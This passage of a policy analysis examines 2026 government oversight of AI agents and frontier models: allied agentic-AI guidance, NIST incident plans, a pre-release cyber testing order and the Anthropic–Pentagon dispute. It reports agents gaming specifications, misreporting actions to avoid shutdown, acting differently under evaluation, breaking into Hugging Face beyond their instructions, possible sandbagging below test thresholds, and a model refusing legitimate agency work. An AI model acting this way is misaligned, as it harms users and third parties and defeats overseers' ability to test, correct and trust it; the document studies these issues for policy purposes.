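The National Law Review article is mistaken in calling the key practices the first government effort to advise on the risks of AI agents. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced broader guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), for organisations that design, build or use agents. The Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

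The allied agencies include goal misalignment, in which an agent pursues its objective in ways its developers did not anticipate, among their "behaviour risks". In one example, an agent tasked with keeping a computer system running blocks security updates because they require restarts. This is specification gaming, or satisfying a goal as written while defeating its purpose. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, misreport their actions to avoid shutdown, or conceal weaknesses they discover.

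Prompt injection and poisoned data appear under the same heading. This grouping has an advantage for users over the key practices, because the same precautions limit the damage whatever the cause. For example, an agent that cannot delete logs will not delete them on an attacker's instructions or on its own initiative. The agencies recommend that organisations put AI security inside existing cybersecurity frameworks and check an agent's permissions at each action as well as at start-up. Checking each action would not stop the ammunition agent, since all nine of its orders were individually permitted, so the brigade would need a limit on total spending over a period.

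The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to a real case in August. An AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. The directorate identified the behaviour as specification gaming.

This case fits the October definition poorly because the definition protects limits that the agent's operator imposed, and the gym that set the booking rule did not operate the assistant. An investigator would have to argue that the operator implicitly expected the assistant to respect other people's rules. That argument is reasonable, but it means the definition protects an outsider's rules only indirectly.

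The allied agencies are also much more cautious than US policy on adoption. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems, though they acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in defence. A logistics agent that reads classified reports would go against this advice. A month later, NSPM-11 directed agencies to make frontier models broadly available to their staff without delay. An agency can follow both policies if most staff use chatbots for routine work, but it will have trouble doing so if it gives agents operational tasks.

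### NIST's plan to split its guidance

NIST's main guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, concerns cybersecurity incidents. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, presented at a workshop in May, Nelson (2026) explained that the working definition covers AI as a victim or target, but not in some other roles, such as helping an attacker deceive people.

The workshop's report, NIST IR 8621, proposes a wider scope. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. This division follows the two classes of incident that Raunak and Cihon proposed at the same workshop. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

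Responders to the attack on Hugging Face might need both parts, because it was a cybersecurity incident for the victim and an unintended action for the company running the test. NIST could address this by telling responders when to move from one part to the other. The larger worry is that Part B is the less certain of the two, even though it would fill the main gap in existing guidance.

Workshop participants identified practical problems that affect both kinds of incident. Isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to many connected services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same model can respond differently to similar inputs. Participants wanted contracts to require suppliers to notify customers of incidents, which would help agencies that buy agents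 rather than train them.

### Criticism of the key practices

Critics most often object that the practices are voluntary, and the record of 2026 supports this objection. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Companies that hesitate to report an embarrassing incident are the least likely to follow a voluntary practice.

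A legal duty to report would have solved only part of the problem, however. Nobody noticed the false tip to Philadelphia police for 72 days, so a deadline running from discovery would not have started until then. Better monitoring would have helped more in that case. The duty might still encourage companies to look harder, but it could also discourage them from looking at all unless the law penalised poor monitoring too.

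TechRadar also objects that the agencies wrote for developers and offer victims little. This is largely right. The practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They may also apply to deployers, the agencies add, but the Philadelphia police were not deploying an agent either. The article recommends that organisations keep logs for longer than 90 days, record agents' actions where the agents cannot alter the record, and make sure AI companies know whom to contact. It also points out that the monitoring practice does not list the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The advice is sensible, even though the author's security company may gain from it.

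For victims, the event is usually an ordinary intrusion, which NIST's existing guidance covers. The main thing they lacked in 2026 was prompt notice, which the key practices ask developers to give. The article's further criticism, that the definition leaves out prompt injection, is less persuasive because other rules already cover it.

The best argument for the agencies' approach is speed. They published about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, while some of the companies were still finding earlier incidents. By contrast, SC Media's *One report, many missions* describes how CISA was still finalizing a mandatory rule on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2026, four years after Congress ordered it. A binding rule written in the summer of 2026 might also have put the wrong definition into law, and the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details.

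Voluntary guidance can also gain force without legislation. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers expect courts, insurers and contract drafters to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, although the agencies state that the document is not legal or compliance guidance. If the lawyers are right, a company that ignored the practices could be harder to defend after an incident. This pressure acts slowly and is strongest on companies that outsiders can sue.

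### Military agents already in use

No public rule appears to require the armed forces to follow the key practices for agents they already use. A brigade could still adopt the definition of a control incident, since it covers incidents during use. In a press release, the NSA goes further than the joint document by strongly encouraging, but not requiring, all organisations that use AI to follow the practices. It calls them particularly important for people who protect national security systems in the Department of War and its contractors.

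Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a logistics agent. The governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered may cover such an agent, and the incident repository proposed in the Senate committee's draft defence bill might too, if Congress enacts the bill.

Another Senate bill, S. 5601, would create voluntary guidance and reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), contractors would have to report espionage, theft, sabotage and other threats to the security of their models. They would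 have 72 hours to report any development that presented an acute national security risk.

That last clause is broad enough to cover an agent that attacked a military network on its own. The rest of the bill concerns people who steal or tamper with models, and it would place duties on suppliers, not on the units that use their products. If the brigade's agent evaded a spending limit, probably neither the brigade nor the supplier would have to report it.

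A House bill addresses these incidents more directly. It would require developers to report to the Commerce Department within seven days when a model tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. This duty also falls on developers, so a military unit that found such behaviour in the field would have to rely on its supplier to report it.

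### The White House task force

On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its tasks is to review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and to recommend improvements, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). It has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027.

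On 17 October, the day after the key practices came out, Clayton said the group was considering mandatory reporting for AI developers. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its maker. Speaking of agents that hack websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk.

After Anthropic's visa applications came to light, the task force went further and declared that notifying victims and repairing harm were "not optional" but a national security duty. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the statement, which the group gave to Axios, came with no reported means of checking compliance and no sanctions. The Polish broadcaster RMF FM also noted the lack of penalties in RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. A company that delayed might face political pressure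 or lose government business, but other laws would determine what it legally had to report.

In November, Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair and the Pentagon's technology chief, told members about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Reuters did not report that any standard was finished. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that gives companies some protection when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire the following month. Reuters did not report any discussion of the armed forces' own agents.

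## Government testing of dangerous capabilities before release

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond their instructions, but a model that follows instructions can also do great harm if those instructions come from a criminal or a hostile government. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic restricted early access to about 50 organisations. It raised the number to about 200 on 2 June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). That same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing such models before release.

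### How Executive Order 14409 works

Officials had considered stricter versions. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft would have made the review mandatory and that a later one gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he feared the text would endanger the American lead over China, according to Republic World's *Trump Signs AI Security Order Targeting Frontier Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google*.

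Section 3 of the final order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director determines whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies consult NIST, but it does not lead the work.

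A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners and sets no minimum gap between that release and the public one, although many press reports described this as a review before public release.

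Suppose a developer gives the agencies access to a new model on 1 June and plans to release it to several banks on 1 July. On 28 June, testers find that the model can take over a power company's network. They can warn the developer, which may postpone the release, and suggest adding power companies to the list of partners so that those companies can repair their systems first. But the order gives the testers no power to stop the release, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

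The president could not easily have imposed a mandatory permit. Just Security pointed out that this would need a statute, and the order does not invoke one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a test able to measure when a model has become dangerous is what a mandatory regime would need, if Congress ever created one.

### How voluntary the scheme is in practice

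On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had asked for the change. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

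The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) uses these events to argue that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, since a request carries more weight when the same government has recently taken a competitor's product off the market. It is less conclusive about the order itself, because Commerce used separate export powers before the agencies had finished the framework. Two cases from one month may also be a poor guide to how the permanent system will work. The think tank is critical of Trump but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

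The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but declined to disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the large developers had seen the rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

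There is no complete public list of participants, because companies do not have to disclose that they took part or what the tests found, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). OpenAI is the clearest known participant. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in its own risk framework, and that it would ask government agencies to evaluate the model (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). CBS News reported that Altman later confirmed to reporters that the company had submitted Astra for review. The White House also discussed the framework with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

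Semafor also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top models and exempt cheaper ones. This would spare small companies a burden, but an attacker could still use a foreign model, or a cheap one with extra training. NIST's centre does evaluate some foreign models, though.

The choice of trusted partners has drawn particular suspicion because the order sets no criteria for it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but warned that the government could use this discretion against companies it was in dispute with. The Center for American Progress raised the possibility that an administration could give a new model to one party's committee before an election and withhold it from the other's. That would be hard to justify under the order, which ties early access to secure innovation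 and the protection of critical infrastructure. But if the government keeps its list of partners and the reasons for choosing them secret, outsiders could not tell that it had ignored those purposes.

### What government tests have found

NIST's centre had tested models before the order. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A developer might therefore submit the same model twice, once for NIST's unclassified evaluation and once for the classified benchmark that decides whether it is a covered frontier model. The order does not specify what happens if the two tests give different results.

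The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, but it has published more of its findings. In April 2026 it reported on an early version of Mythos. Testers placed the model in a simulated company network and told it to take over the network, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take people about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

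Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The result still matters because an attacker can try more than once. At a 30% success rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But the simulated network had no staff defending it. In a real company, a failed first attempt might set off an alarm and make the second much harder.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the public could lose one of its best sources of information about what these models can do. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent criticisms.)

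Senator Mark Warner has described a more alarming event, in which an Anthropic model breached classified systems. His claim deserves to be taken seriously because he receives secret briefings as the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. But no published report appears to confirm it, and it could refer to a test or a real incident. "Breached" could mean that the model started with an ordinary user's login inside a test copy of a network and gained extra permissions, or that it broke in from outside. A break-in from outside would be far more surprising, because classified networks are normally cut off from the internet. Without the starting conditions and the number of attempts, nobody can compare the claim with the British result.

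### Disclosing or keeping the flaws that AI finds

When a government agency discovers an unknown flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the maker, who can patch it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign computers. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA. Representatives of about ten departments and agencies then weigh how widely people use the software, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement. The charter favours disclosure in most cases.

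The process was designed for small numbers of flaws. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 through it, including ten that it had decided in earlier years to keep secret. Mythos found thousands within months. At half an hour per flaw, the representatives would need 1,500 hours, or more than 37 working weeks, to review 3,000 flaws. They would have to delegate or automate most of the decisions.

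AI also weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, since other people can search for it with similar models. If ten foreign groups each have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 40%. If better models raise each group's chance to 20%, the combined chance rises to 89%, and a secret flaw in American software becomes mostly a danger to Americans. Disclosing everything at once would also be dangerous, because a company with 500 newly reported flaws cannot patch them all in a week, and attackers could exploit the unpatched ones.

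Executive Order 14409 addresses this second problem. It gave the Treasury until early July to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, verify them, decide which to repair first and help distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, and that a central store of sensitive model details and threat data would attract attackers.

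The order does not explain how the clearinghouse relates to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A private company that uses its own model to find a software flaw can report it directly to the software's maker, because the process covers only flaws that come to the government. The rules are less clear when an agency finds the flaw while testing a developer's unreleased model. The process's charter allows exceptions where an agreement with a partner restricts what the government may reveal, and the order says access to covered models will come with nondisclosure requirements. Those requirements are presumably meant to protect the developer's trade secrets, but a broad one could keep a flaw in someone else's software out of the normal review.

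The NSA has a role in both bodies, and it gains from keeping software flaws secret as well as from fixing them. That conflict is old, and the agency's knowledge of attacks also makes its help useful. A simple rule could reduce the worry by requiring that flaws found during a model's review go to the software's maker by default, with a written reason for any exception.

Some vulnerabilities, such as weaknesses in encryption standards, have no single vendor to notify. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. At almost the same time, the White House said the companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The two statements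 are compatible because replacing an encryption standard across banks, phones and government networks takes years, so it makes sense to start well before anyone can exploit the weakness.

### Whether the benchmark should stay secret

A published set of test tasks soon loses its value. Developers could train on the answers, either deliberately or because the tasks were in data collected from the web, and a high score would then reflect memorization. A developer could also train a model to fall just short of a known threshold to avoid designation. A detailed list of the attacks that worry the NSA would also show foreign hackers where to look. Semafor argues that the scheme's main benefit to the government is a head start in understanding new offensive and defensive capabilities, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway.

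The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether the testers made a mistake. Suppose a model counts as covered if it completes at least 50 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 48% would still reach 50 about 38% of the time by luck, and one with a true rate of 55% would fall short about 13% of the time. Repeating the test would reduce these errors, but outsiders cannot find out whether the agencies repeated it, including a developer that disputes its designation or a citizen who wonders why a powerful model was not designated.

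Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and do not take money from the developers. Their checks would help catch technical errors, but would be weaker protection against political misuse, because the centres depend on the Department of Defense for contracts and the agencies would keep the final decision.

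De Mooy suggests separating the threshold from the tests. Export rules have long publicly stated the encryption key length or processor speed that brings a product under control, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The analogy is imperfect because anybody can count the bits in an encryption key, but a developer needs good tests to find out whether its model crosses a capability threshold. A description of the threshold in words would still be useful. OpenAI publishes one for its critical level without telling attackers anything they could use. A model reaches that level if, with little or no human help, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

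The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* goes further, proposing that the government publish the severity threshold that separates a repairable bug from an emergency, how much notice a company gets before an order takes effect, and how to appeal. Most of this is legal procedure, and the arguments for keeping a benchmark secret do not apply to it. The government could classify every test task and still tell companies how much notice they will get.

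### Biological weapons and loss of control

The order's benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Critics see the omission of biological weapons and loss of control as the scheme's main gap.

In practice the gap may be smaller for general-purpose models, because a model among the best at programming is usually also among the best at answering biology questions. The access clause also doesn't restrict agencies to cyber tests, so once a developer has given the government access to a covered model, the two could agree to test it for other dangers. The gap is wider for specialised tools, such as a model trained only to design proteins, which would score close to zero on any test of hacking.

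Cyber capability also matters for loss of control, because a model needs some skill at hacking to escape from a secure test environment. The benchmark may therefore identify models that could escape, but it does not show whether they would try. The July attack on Hugging Face happened because agents used their skills against a target nobody had given them. An agency that wanted to predict such behaviour would have to watch what models do when an unauthorised shortcut is available.

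Other programmes cover some of this ground.

| Programme or proposal | Cyberattack | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | No | No | No |
| NIST's AI centre | Yes | Yes | Not a stated priority | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| White House accord | In part | No | In part, through companies' own controls | No |
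| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes | Biological only | Yes | Yes, through a judge |

Biden's NSM-25 assigned the testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks to the Department of Energy, and no public replacement for that instruction is known. The White House accord of September includes promised controls against hacking by models, which makes it closer to a rule on loss of control. CNA reported that on 3 December the six signatory companies agreed to hire their own external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027.

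Anthropic's private draft bill covers all three dangers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer could foreseeably and soon cause losses above $1 billion, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency could suspend the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits after the events of June, though the need to convince a judge would protect its competitors equally.

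Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) takes a more hopeful view of the order. She argues that as other risks grow, the government can build on the classified benchmarks, the way to identify the most capable models, and closer work with industry. These measures could carry over to biology, but the NSA's expertise is in computers, so different people would need to write a biological benchmark and interpret the results.

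### The Pentagon's own assessment bodies

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up two AI bodies of its own. The first, due by 1 June 2026, is a cross-functional team for assessing and overseeing AI models. It has until June 2027 to develop a common framework for judging the models that the Pentagon uses. The second, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, was due by 1 April 2026. It examines how the Pentagon should respond to much more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence, an AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks.

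Both have a different job from the NSA, which assesses what a model would let an outsider do. The assessment team judges whether the model is fit for military use. Its work would matter more day to day for the brigade with the logistics agent, because a model well below the NSA's threshold could still order too little fuel in the Arctic.

### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal from November, would replace the yes-or-no designation with published hazard levels. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write them within six months. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. The proposal is not a bill and has no legal force.

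The scale is modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds, which inspectors can measure. The danger of an AI model is harder to measure, because extra training or better tools can bring out abilities that the first tests missed. Biosafety levels are the better comparison because they rest on expert judgement about how a pathogen spreads and whether a treatment exists, and laboratories have used them for decades without an exact measurement of risk. An AI scale would also need a rule for reassessing a model after its developer changed it.

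Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities, much as federal inspectors work full time at nuclear power plants. They could also catch problems that arise before a 30-day pre-release review begins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, when such a review might not yet have begun. A resident examiner could have asked beforehand whether the test machines were isolated. But examiners would need to understand the technology as well as the staff they check do, and the government would have to compete with those same companies to hire them.

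The third part of the proposal would require military and intelligence AI contractors to disclose known risks and serious incidents. Those that knowingly hid dangers or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability and penalties. According to the proposal, AI has no equivalent of the safety reviews and independent tests that weapons must pass. That is too strong, because Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests of AI in weapons, but it is fair for the many military systems that are not weapons. The complaint about liability also has some basis. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company can meet this last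 condition without ever having looked for dangers.

Three bills in Congress resemble parts of the proposal. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, but independent organisations would do the checking. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but say most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Developers released several generations of models in the last 18 months, so the voluntary scheme and its secret benchmark would probably have to cover several more before those measures took effect.

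## When a supplier's safety limits count as a vulnerability

Several bills in Congress would let officials stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The armed forces, by contrast, worry that a company might stop them from using a model they already rely on.

### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, the White House tells national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract terms "or other means". The clause covers what a supplier could do, so a company with a secret off switch would breach it even if it never used the switch.

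The memorandum doesn't make clear whether the words about approval apply to the whole list or only to modifications. If they apply only to modifications, a supplier can't have an off switch, even one the government has agreed to. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* takes the looser reading, under which a supplier may disable or change a system if the government approves first. The memorandum also doesn't define "materially", so a supplier can't be sure whether a small update counts.

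Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One refusal would presumably not amount to a pattern. The requirement also covers contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. The agency can terminate for default, when a supplier has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

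Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to one year when national security requires the relationship, such as for urgent operations or testing. They must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not mention renewals.

A developer might regard the same controls as safeguards. In October 2026 OpenAI told California's governor that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A military buyer could accept such a control if it operated the control itself, but treat it as a supply risk if the developer did.

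Usage limits are harder to classify. A limit that exists only in a contract gives the supplier no way to stop the system, so it may fall outside the clause. But a refusal that the developer trained into the model prevents some uses, whoever operates it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the relationship broke down. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

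In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later noted that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

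Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

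The NSA and other parts of the government continued to work with Anthropic despite the break, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The Pentagon also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two courts, two statutes

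Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to pause the other designation. The appeals court weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

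On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over contract terms. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA refers to the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation, like the other items, required malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority disagreed, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The majority also saw the dispute as a failed contract negotiation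 and found no link between the designation and Anthropic's speech.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court therefore based its concern about reliability on the company's role in training the model and its ability to supply updates. Most software suppliers could also send a harmful update.

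The court also cited an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. The agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The incident shows that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate work, but any developer's model might also refuse legitimate requests, and testing before deployment could reveal many such refusals.

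On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought this one would probably succeed because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

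Until the court acts, the FASCSA designation stands. Steptoe noted that its practical reach is uncertain because, by mid-October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply it broadly. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He complained about terms against battlefield management and weapons development. Those terms are broader than the two limits described in Lin's ruling.

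### OpenAI's contract and principles

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The limits it announced on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons sounded much like Anthropic's, and The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could have obtained terms that Anthropic could not.

Whether a supplier's safety limits count as a vulnerability depends partly on their wording. The published clauses in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow use for "all lawful purposes". They prohibit the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the prohibition may add little to existing policy.

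OpenAI says its contract preserves today's standards even if the law or policy later changes. However, the published clauses give a date only for the directive, in a sentence about testing, and the reference to human control is undated. The limits on surveillance are more specific, with language added by 2 March that prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

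The technical arrangements also differ.

| | Claude Gov, as described in Lin's ruling | OpenAI's deployment, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier see how the military uses it? | No, it cannot read the prompts | To some extent, since it says it can independently check its limits |
| Can the supplier intervene during use? | No, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model | It runs and updates the safety filters |
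| What enforces the usage limits? | The contract | The contract, filters and cleared OpenAI staff |

According to these accounts, the supplier the Pentagon accepted had more technical power to interrupt its work than the one it excluded. The Pentagon knew about OpenAI's filters when it signed, so the arrangement could satisfy the looser reading of NSPM-11, which came out three months later. If the filters can block a military request, the arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the strict reading.

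On 8 July OpenAI published national security principles that also apply to its existing Pentagon work. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company's contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons systems.

The full principles are more permissive on weapons than that summary suggests. OpenAI does not require a human to decide on every action, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and other constraints. This is close to the Pentagon's directive. The company also says sustained misalignment with a partner may lead it to "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership". A commander might see that as the same risk of withdrawal the Pentagon feared from Anthropic.

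### The argument for the state

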